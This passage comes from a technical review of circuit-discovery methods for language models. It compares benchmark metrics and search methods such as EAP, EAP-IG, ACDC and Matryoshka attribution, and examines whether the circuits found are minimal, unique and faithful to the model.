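CPR, the circuit performance ratio, rewards circuits for favouring the right answer as strongly as possible, even beyond the full model. CMD, the circuit–model distance, penalises any departure from the full model, so it is closer to faithfulness as used so far. MIB approximates both metrics using circuits of ten sizes.

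The table gives CMD averaged over the 11 combinations, for the methods that ran on all of them. The last column is for the small model with a known IOI circuit.

| Method | CMD, average | CMD, IOI in GPT-2 Small | CMD, ARC Challenge in Llama | Area under the ROC curve, known circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP-IG, blending inputs | 0.07 | 0.03 | 0.22 | 0.71 |
| EAP | 0.08 | 0.03 | 0.18 | 0.73 |
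| EAP-IG, blending activations | 0.09 | 0.03 | 0.37 | 0.81 |
| Integrated gradients, whole components | 0.32 | 0.27 | 0.67 | 0.62 |
| Information flow routes | 0.61 | 0.42 | 0.76 | 0.71 |
| Random edges | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.44 |

Mueller and colleagues rank EAP-IG with blended inputs first on CMD and CPR combined. On CMD alone, its average lead over plain EAP is less than 0.01. The version that blends activations layer by layer does best on several tasks but worse on ARC in Llama, and its number of passes grows with the number of layers. With five steps, it requires about 160 passes for the 32 layers of Llama-3.1 8B, compared with five for blending inputs.

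Selecting whole components does much worse because MIB counts all of a component's outgoing edges towards the circuit's size. A head whose output matters to only one later head therefore adds as much to the circuit's size as a head whose output matters to every later component.

Two methods have results for only three combinations of model and task, because uniform gradient sampling needed too much memory for the larger models and measuring every edge's effect exactly took too long. Uniform gradient sampling, the benchmark's mask method, scored 0.03 on IOI in both GPT-2 Small and Qwen, and 0.20 on Qwen's multiple-choice questions. Exact measurement scored 0.02, 0.49 and 0.36 on the same three, so exact measurements do not guarantee a good circuit. Mueller and colleagues suggest that they may have used too few prompts, and that the effects of single edges may not sum to their combined effect.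 On the model with the known circuit, exact measurement did worse than chance, at 0.28.

MIB has no result for ACDC, so its ranking cannot settle the comparison between ACDC and its successors.

### Why a good score can hide failures in small circuits

CMD weights all circuit sizes equally, so circuits with less than 5% of the edges get only about a twentieth of the weight, even though nearly every circuit anyone has tried to interpret is that small.

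A method could score 0.03, the same as EAP on IOI in GPT-2 Small, while failing completely at 600 edges. Suppose its circuits recover nothing with 2% of the edges or fewer, and match the full model perfectly from 5% upwards. The area between 0.1% and 2% is 0.019, and the straight line from failure at 2% to success at 5% adds 0.015, for a total of 0.034.

This helps explain EAP's contradictory results. In Bhaskar and colleagues' test, EAP's circuits had 3.4% of the edges, which is within the range that hardly affects CMD. MIB also measures the logit difference, and a circuit that no longer predicts a name can still get a perfect score on that, though not on KL divergence.

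More accurate integration of the gradients may not help small circuits either. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) introduces CEAP, another method that follows a path from the corrupted prompt to the clean one. Its circuits were as consistent with one another as EAP-IG's, and often more so, but no more faithful overall. According to the paper, this is because the scores describe states along that path, and replacing the excluded edges moves the model off it.

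### Later entries

*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes entries from three teams in a competition based on MIB. One team started Edge Pruning from EAP-IG scores, then averaged the resulting scores with those of three gradient methods. On IOI in GPT-2 Small, this raised CPR to 2.43, from 1.85 for EAP-IG alone. The team ran it only on the two smallest models, and CMD barely changed on IOI. Nikankin and colleagues' edge selection got some of the best CMD scores, but did worse than EAP-IG on multiple-choice questions in Llama (0.45 compared with 0.14).

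The third team scored entire paths from input to output instead of single edges. Its method reached a CMD of 0.02 on IOI in GPT-2 Small, but 0.57 in Qwen. *Circuit Fingerprints* (2026), which traces circuits from the geometry of the answer tokens, reports CMD and CPR comparable to those of EAP and EAP-IG across four model families.

By September 2026, *Matryoshka attribution* led MIB's leaderboard with an average CPR of 5.6, compared with 1.95 for the runner-up. It trains one mask for all circuit sizes by drawing a random size at each step. For component edges, this takes 5,000 backward passes per task, while the paper lists 7,200 to 114,000 training sequences for uniform gradient sampling.

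Circuits that matched the full model at every size would have a CPR of about 1. A CPR of 5.6 means that, averaged over sizes, the circuits favour the right answer more than five times as strongly as the full model does, so they do the task well but do not reproduce the model's behaviour. The paper acknowledges that CPR has no upper limit and depends mostly on large circuits. It proposes a second score, the share of prompts on which the circuit prefers the right answer, averaged over circuit sizes on a logarithmic scale. On this score, its method's lead over integrated gradients shrinks or disappears, depending on what the mask covers.

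The choice of score can reverse the ranking of two methods. *Slaying the Hydra* (Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues, 2026) introduces JuntaLearner, which learns which sets of components do the most damage when corrupted together, and compares it with the component-level circuits from *Matryoshka attribution* on MIB's public test set. The *Matryoshka attribution* circuits had the higher CPR, mostly because they overshot the full model. JuntaLearner did better on CMD, where lower is better, averaging about 0.24 against about 0.92 for *Matryoshka attribution*. A method that recovered nothing until every component was included would score better than 0.92.

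*Matryoshka attribution* found circuits that recovered performance at smaller sizes than JuntaLearner's did, so its high CMD does not make it a bad search method. It was trained to maximize the logit difference, but it accepts other objectives, and training it to match the full model's predictions might reduce the overshoot.

Vaidyanathan and colleagues also compared methods for ranking attention heads on five tasks in each of three models. Their summary score gives more weight to small circuits and does not reward overshooting.

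| Method | Keeping only the circuit | Knocking it out |
|---|---|---|
| JuntaLearner, one setting per model | 0.59 | 0.65 |
| Exact effect of each head | 0.59 | 0.64 |
| *Matryoshka attribution* | 0.58 | 0.55 |
| EAP, ranked by signed score | 0.53 | 0.56 |
| EAP, ranked by absolute score | 0.43 | 0.39 |

Measuring each head exactly preserved the behaviour as well as either learned method. It is also feasible, because there are far fewer heads than edges. In GPT-2 Small and Qwen3-1.7B, exact measurement took seconds to minutes, and JuntaLearner took two to eight times as long. In Llama-3.1 8B, which has 1,024 heads, exact measurement took 97 minutes on the slowest task and JuntaLearner took 14 to 16 minutes.

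The two EAP rows use the same scores and differ only in the ranking rule. Ranking by signed score puts harmful heads last, and this choice changed the results more than switching from EAP to a learned method did. If a comparison uses different ranking rules for different methods, its results may mostly reflect the rules rather than the methods.

### What a fair comparison would hold fixed

The existing results for token edges and component edges cannot be compared directly. Darade and Thorat's circuits kept about a fifth of the edges between positions and left every MLP intact, while one of ACDC's IOI circuits kept 1.3% of the edges between components, including MLPs. The studies also used different tasks, models and ways of removing edges.

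A fair test would run both searches on the same candidate edges and prompts, with the same method of removing edges, then compare circuits of equal size on held-out prompts. Both KL divergence and accuracy should be measured with only the selected edges kept. Each method's total time should include the time spent choosing thresholds and other settings. For ACDC, that includes any repeated searches needed to reach a given size, whereas a ranking of edges gives circuits of every size at once.

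Shared code would also help. *CircuitKIT* (2026) puts ACDC, EAP, EAP-IG, PEAP and IBCircuit in one library, so researchers could at least avoid comparing one team's optimised code with another team's slow code.

The base-digit models are small enough for such a test on token edges. ACDC's rule works on any graph whose edges can be removed one at a time, including the 550 links between positions at each layer. One pass of ACDC would take at most 550 evaluations, or about 2.2 million runs of a very small model, compared with up to 840 evaluations for Darade and Thorat's search. To improve on the existing circuits, ACDC would have to find ones with fewer than about 111 links.

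## Is the circuit found minimal, unique and true to the model?

Finding a smaller circuit for the base-digit task would show that the existing circuit is not the smallest possible, but the new one might not be either. Even a circuit of the smallest possible size might not be the only one of that size, and it could produce the model's answers by a different method from the model's.

### How hard it is to find a small circuit

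Adolfi and colleagues proved their hardness results for multilayer perceptrons, with each neuron as a part that the search can keep or remove. They separate circuits that must match the network on one given input from circuits that must match it on every possible input:

| Task | One input | Every input |
|---|---|---|
| Find a sufficient circuit within a size limit | NP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
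| Find a minimal sufficient circuit within a size limit | NP-complete | NP-hard |
| Find a minimal sufficient circuit of any size | open | open |
| Find a quasi-minimal sufficient circuit of any size | polynomial time | open |

No known algorithm solves an NP-complete problem in polynomial time, meaning time bounded by a fixed power of the network's size. If P ≠ NP, as most computer scientists believe, none exists. A Σ₂ᵖ-complete problem is probably harder, because even checking a proposed circuit requires ruling out failure on every input.

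Finding the smallest circuit remains hard even in shallow networks, assuming that the complexity classes FPT and W[1] differ. No efficient algorithm can guarantee a circuit within a fixed number of neurons of the smallest one, or arbitrarily close to it in relative size.

The theorems concern the worst case. They rule out a general guarantee for a fast search such as ACDC, but the minimum IOI circuit in GPT-2 Small may still be easy to find. Trained networks might have a structure that makes the search easier, although Adolfi and colleagues think the evidence so far suggests otherwise.

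The quasi-minimal circuits in the table are sufficient and have at least one known part whose removal breaks them. If a network's parts are removed one after another, in any order, some single removal must turn a working circuit into a failing one, because the full network works and the empty one fails. A binary search can find such a removal, and with it a quasi-minimal circuit, in at most 16 tests for GPT-2 Small's 32,923 component edges. But only one edge is guaranteed to be necessary, and all the others could be unnecessary. Adolfi and colleagues argue that ACDC is well suited to finding circuits of this kind, which would explain why its circuits can include superfluous edges.

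### Checking and proving minimality

A more informative check is to remove each kept edge in turn and test what remains. For the 443-edge IOI circuit that ACDC found, one pass takes 443 tests. If the circuit still passes without an edge, that edge is dropped, and another that seemed essential earlier in the pass may become dispensable. The researcher therefore repeats the passes until no edge can be dropped. In the worst case, each pass removes a single edge and the total is about 98,000 tests. Hadad and colleagues prove that this procedure ends in a locally minimal circuit. Removing several parts together might still shrink it, as in their exclusive-or example.

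One pass would be enough if adding edges to a sufficient circuit never made it insufficient. Hadad and colleagues call this condition monotonicity and prove that it also makes the result subset-minimal. Language models can violate monotonicity, because adding a head that makes the correct name less likely can make a sufficient circuit insufficient.

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, tested whether published circuits contain unnecessary edges. They added random paths to a circuit and measured how much the score changed when they removed an edge from those paths. An edge of the original circuit passed if removing it had a larger effect than 90% of these random removals. The hand-found IOI and Greater-Than circuits both had edges that failed. They could remove about 20% of the IOI circuit and 50% of the Greater-Than circuit with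 little effect on faithfulness. On IOI, faithfulness did not fall steadily as they removed more edges, so monotonicity fails there in practice.

Niels and Iván add in *An evaluation of circuit evaluation metrics* that a circuit can meet the formal criteria Wang and colleagues used for the IOI circuit (faithfulness, completeness and minimality) and still contain a smaller circuit that meets all three.

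When monotonicity holds, Hadad and colleagues can look for the minimum circuit without testing every subset. They search for blocking sets, which are groups of parts whose joint removal makes every circuit fail. A sufficient circuit must contain at least one member of each blocking set. In the earlier example with a direct edge *a* and a relay through *b* and *c*, the smallest blocking sets are {*a*, *b*} and {*a*, *c*}. The smallest set with a member of both is {*a*}, so it is the minimum circuit.

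If the search has found only some of the blocking sets, the same calculation gives a lower bound on the minimum circuit's size. Any sufficient circuit of that size must be minimum. Hadad and colleagues tested groups of up to three parts in small image classifiers, and some circuits found in a single removal pass matched the bound. Testing every group of up to three component edges in GPT-2 Small would take about 6 trillion tests.

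### Many circuits for one task

A task can easily have more than one minimal circuit if many edges each contribute a little. Suppose 40 edges each add 0.1 to a logit difference of 4.0, and a circuit counts as sufficient if it reaches 2.0. Any 20 edges are then sufficient, which gives about 138 billion minimal circuits, and some pairs of them have no edge in common. Yet the model has one mechanism, which uses all 40 edges. If the threshold is raised to 3.6, a minimal circuit needs 36 edges, and any two share at least 32.

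Chen, Jin and colleagues prove more generally that if the contributions of edges are roughly additive, the number of subsets grows so fast with the number of edges that some very different subsets must produce nearly the same output. They also searched for such circuits in GPT-2 using DiscoGP, the mask method that sets removed edges to zero. After finding one circuit, they ran the search again with an added penalty for reusing that circuit's edges.

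For IOI, this produced two circuits that both chose the right name on every prompt. They had 1,158 and 1,289 edges, and shared only 96. Their overlap, the number of shared edges divided by the number of distinct edges across both circuits, was 4.1%. Pairs of circuits for eight other tasks and subtasks overlapped by 5% to 11%, with accuracies of at least 91.3%. Circuits also differed without the penalty. In 20 IOI searches that differed only in their random starting values, just 20 edges appeared in every circuit, while 6,560 appeared in at least one.

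Chen, Jin and colleagues conclude that a circuit is one of many valid mechanisms and that the alternatives are active in the model's normal operation. The first claim is convincing if "valid" means sufficient by their test. The second doesn't follow, because they tested each circuit with everything else set to zero, which doesn't show how much the circuit contributes when the whole model is running.

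Their knockout results are also evidence against the model having two independent mechanisms for IOI. Removing the 1,158-edge circuit from the full model leaves 93% of the other circuit's edges in place (1,193 of 1,289), but accuracy falls to 46.2%, slightly worse than guessing between the two names. The remaining edges evidently cannot do the task in that setting, either because they need the 96 shared edges or because other active parts of the model interfere.

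The circuits also share more than their low overlap suggests. In another 20 searches, this time with the penalty, only 11 edges appeared in every circuit, but 20 independent random circuits of the same size would almost never all share even one edge. Those 11 edges alone reached more than 90% accuracy. They include the three-edge chain through head 10.7 described earlier, which reached 86.7% by itself. When Chen, Jin and colleagues prohibited all three edges, the search could no longer find a circuit for IOI with more than 80% accuracy.

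They reply that the chain is unnecessary once the prompts are split by which name comes first. Separate searches on each group found accurate circuits without it. However, within each group the correct name is always in the same place, so a circuit could succeed by copying the first or second name without detecting which one is repeated. The split may therefore replace IOI with an easier task. Testing each circuit on the other group's prompts would show whether it relies on this shortcut.

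How much the circuits differ also depends on what they have to preserve, as in the 40-edge example. When Chen, Jin and colleagues used Edge Pruning to find IOI circuits that only had to choose the right name, the two least similar circuits overlapped by 6.4%. When the circuits had to match the model's full prediction, the lowest overlap was 34%. A stricter requirement makes the circuit less arbitrary, but not unique.

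### Different edges or different mechanisms

Two circuits with different edges may carry out the same computation. Bayat Makou and colleagues tried to find out whether they do by changing the input while keeping the task fixed. Each prompt contains five words, a target word, ten unrelated words and then the first five words again, so the model should repeat the target. They drew the words from one of four bands of word frequency in the training data, or from all four together. For each of the five conditions, they ran ACDC on three separate samples of prompts in each of five Pythia models, which gave 75 circuits.

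Circuits from the same condition overlapped slightly more than circuits from different conditions. If this difference reflected separate mechanisms for rare and common words, edges found in only one condition should mainly raise accuracy in that condition. Bayat Makou and colleagues added these edges to the core shared by all five conditions and measured the gain in accuracy. The last column gives the average gain in the other conditions as a share of the gain in the condition where the edges were found.

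| Model | Overlap, same condition | Overlap, different conditions | Accuracy kept by the common core | Gain that carries over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 0.80 | 0.76 | 71% | 81% |
| Pythia-160M | 0.59 | 0.56 | 67% | 93% |
| Pythia-410M | 0.45 | 0.43 | 53% | 96% |
| Pythia-1B | 0.48 | 0.47 | 45% | 94% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.39 | 0.37 | 14% | 97% |

The supposedly specialised edges helped almost equally in all five conditions, but answered no prompts correctly by themselves. In the four larger models, edges found in at least three conditions recovered nearly all of the full circuit's accuracy. The edges found in all five did much worse, especially in the largest model, because ACDC often selected different edges for the same function. The intersection of many circuits can therefore omit a function that every circuit needs.

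To check that their tests could detect separate mechanisms, Bayat Makou and colleagues trained small transformers on a task with two rules. The opening token determined whether the model should copy a word from the prompt or answer from a memorised table. In six of the models, direct knockouts confirmed that copying depended on attention heads and answering from the table depended on MLPs. Circuits for the same rule overlapped by 0.79, compared with 0.21 for circuits for different rules. Edges specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other.

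This control makes it unlikely that rare and common words use entirely different routes, but their routes could still differ somewhat. With interchange ablation, the extra edges helped their own condition 1.6 to 2.9 percentage points more than the others. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute this advantage to the ablation method, because it disappeared with zero ablation and was not statistically significant with mean ablation. But zero ablation left the three largest models near chance, so there was little accuracy to compare. With mean ablation, the advantage in those models was 5 to 7 points, larger than with interchange ablation but more variable. ACDC also pools each edge over positions, so the test would not detect two conditions using the same edge at different positions.

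Bayat Makou and colleagues also swapped the state at the final position between prompts from different bands. In the four larger models, the output followed the swapped state in at least 94% of cases, about as often as when both prompts came from the same band. This is weaker evidence about the mechanism because the swap worked best in late layers, where the state may already contain the answer, and two mechanisms could store their answers in the same form.

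Comparing separately trained models adds another difficulty. In *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, Sheng and Fu (2026) trained transformers of about 416 million parameters to predict the next step of short proofs in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics. Four tasks needed a single logical rule, and five needed a combination of rules. A program generated the proofs, so Sheng and Fu could change names and add irrelevant premises without changing the rules.

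Sheng and Fu compared a dense model with one in which 75% of the weights were zero. The two models' circuits shared few groups of connections, in some cases barely more than a random baseline. The overlap between the circuits' ten highest-scoring attention heads was high, but many heads had equal scores, and the overlap fell sharply when Sheng and Fu broke ties at random instead of by a fixed rule.

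High overlap between two models' circuits needs as much checking as low overlap, because the selection rule alone can produce it. Each model has 1,024 heads. If every head had the same score and a fixed rule kept the ten lowest-numbered heads, two unrelated models would have identical circuits. If ten heads were chosen at random from each model instead, the circuits would share 0.1 heads on average. Sheng and Fu recommend reporting which kind of circuit the search extracted, how it selected heads and what the comparison counted.

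### How a matching circuit can misstate the computation

Removing part of a model can change what the rest of it does. Suppose a regular copying head adds 3.0 to the logit difference and a backup head adds 0.2. If the regular head is removed, the backup adds 2.8 instead.

| Heads present | Logit difference | Share of the full model's |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 3.2 | 100% |
| Regular head only | 3.0 | 94% |
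| Backup head only | 2.8 | 88% |

If a circuit has to preserve 85% of the effect, a search that tests the regular head first will remove it and keep the backup. The resulting circuit is sufficient and minimal, but its only head normally supplies 6% of the effect. A knockout test also understates the regular head's contribution, because removing that head lowers the logit difference by only 0.4, although it normally supplies 3.0.

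The heads that Wang and colleagues found in GPT-2 Small behave this way. McGrath and colleagues (2023) described the pattern more generally as the Hydra effect, in which other heads contribute more after a researcher removes an important one. A researcher can look for it by comparing what each kept head does in the circuit and in an ordinary run. In the example, the backup's contribution rises from 0.2 to 2.8, so the circuit has changed the backup's role.

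The replacement values can also contribute to the circuit's output, as when a corrupted IOI prompt still leads the model to predict a name. Shi and colleagues found that knocking out the IOI and Greater-Than circuits with interchange ablation did more damage than replacing every edge in the model. One possible reason is that the remaining edges push towards a wrong answer, whereas a fully corrupted run favours no answer. The effect did not occur with zero ablation, where removing more edges generally did more damage.

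Hadad and colleagues can prove how well some circuits withstand such changes. They join a network and its circuit into one larger network, then use a verification program to bound the difference between the two outputs over a continuous range of inputs or replacement values. They first chose circuits in the usual way, by testing them with zeros or means as replacement values. On four image datasets, only 33% to 63% of these circuits stayed within the allowed difference for every replacement value in the range.

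The usual tests also missed failures on slightly altered images. Only 9.5% to 46.5% of ordinary circuits stayed close to the model throughout a small neighbourhood of the test images. All the circuits that the verification program had checked at every step did so, and they were only slightly larger. Finding a verified circuit took 3 to 50 minutes on average, compared with less than a second for an ordinary one. Hadad and colleagues acknowledge that current verification programs cannot handle state-of-the-art models.

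Even such a proof covers only the circuit's outputs. In the backup example, a verified circuit could match the model's outputs over the whole range while relying on the wrong head.

### Statistical tests of published circuits

Shi and colleagues turned the usual claims about circuits into statistical tests. They applied them to six circuits, two of which came from compiled programs and had known answers. Besides the test for unnecessary edges, they used two strict tests:

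- **Equivalence:** on a random prompt, the circuit should score higher than the model about as often as it scores lower, with each happening 40% to 60% of the time.
- **Independence:** after a knockout of the circuit, the scores of what remains should have no statistical relation to the full model's scores.

| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | No unnecessary edges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two compiled programs | pass | pass | pass |
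| Induction | fail | pass | pass |
| Docstring | fail | fail | pass |
| IOI | fail | fail | fail |
| Greater-Than | fail | fail | fail |

The compiled circuits passed every test, so a correct circuit can pass them. Failing the equivalence test is less serious than it sounds, because the test measures how often the circuit scores below the model, not by how much. A circuit that scored 3.99 whenever the model scored 4.00 would fail, while one that scored three points too high on half the prompts and three points too low on the rest would pass.

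Passing a test can also be weak evidence. A circuit passes the equivalence and independence tests if the researchers cannot detect a difference, and differences are harder to detect with few prompts. Shi and colleagues did not measure how often their tests miss a real difference. The Docstring circuit passed the edge test even though they could remove a few of its edges without harm. The random additions to that circuit had almost no effect, so its own edges needed only a tiny effect to pass.

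Easier tests compare a circuit with random ones. The IOI and Greater-Than circuits were more faithful than random circuits with 90% of the model's edges. This shows that the hand-found circuits are far from arbitrary, but the test is easier to pass than the 90% figure makes it seem. If each edge had an independent 90% chance of inclusion, a random circuit would contain all of a given set of 50 edges only 0.5% of the time, so most random circuits would lack something important.

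### The case for the circuits

The circuits in these studies differ more in structure than in behaviour. In Pythia-1.4B, only 21% to 27% of edges appeared in all three circuits from the same frequency condition. But across the five models, circuits were about as accurate on held-out prompts from another sample as on those from their own (the ratio was between 0.99 and 1.02). Changing ACDC's threshold by one step made the circuits two to three times larger or smaller, but changed the share of the gain that carried over between conditions by at most 5.5 percentage points. In the base-digit models, two of the three random seeds gave the same set of relations.

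The stable edges also belong to components with recognisable functions. Earlier work explains copying in two steps: some heads read the previous token, then induction heads find the earlier occurrence and copy what came next. In Pythia-1.4B, all 25 heads that attended to the answer in this way were in the core common to every condition. Heads that mostly attend to the first token were much rarer in the core than elsewhere. If ACDC had found arbitrary edges that happened to give the right output, we would have little reason to expect the stable ones to match a mechanism already known from other evidence.

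Comparing internal states can partly check whether a circuit reaches the right answer by a different route from the full model. Bayat Makou and colleagues compared the residual streams of each circuit with those of the full model, using a similarity measure on which 1 means the same geometry. The median similarity was at least 0.93. A backup head could still have taken over from a regular one, because both would write similar information to the stream, but a completely different computation would probably have lowered the similarity more.

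Circuit stability may also be informative about the model itself. *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (2025) reports that the stability of a model's circuits across a task's inputs predicts how well the model generalises. This result would be surprising if circuits differed only because of noise in the search.

Predicting the effects of new interventions tests a circuit more directly. In a sparse model trained further by reinforcement learning, Sheng and Fu removed the components that appeared in the circuits for combined proofs but not in the circuits for the single rules involved. Accuracy fell on the combined proofs and stayed largely intact on the single rules. The single-rule result is more informative, because general damage to the model would have lowered that accuracy too. The drop on combined proofs is unsurprising, since the search had selected the components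 for those tasks.

A circuit can also be used to predict mistakes that played no part in the search for it. For example, the bracket-counting circuit in OpenAI's weight-sparse model was used to predict the model's mistakes on very long lists. Another circuit might give the same outputs on short lists without implying those mistakes, so this test can distinguish between circuits that a kept-only test on the original prompts cannot.
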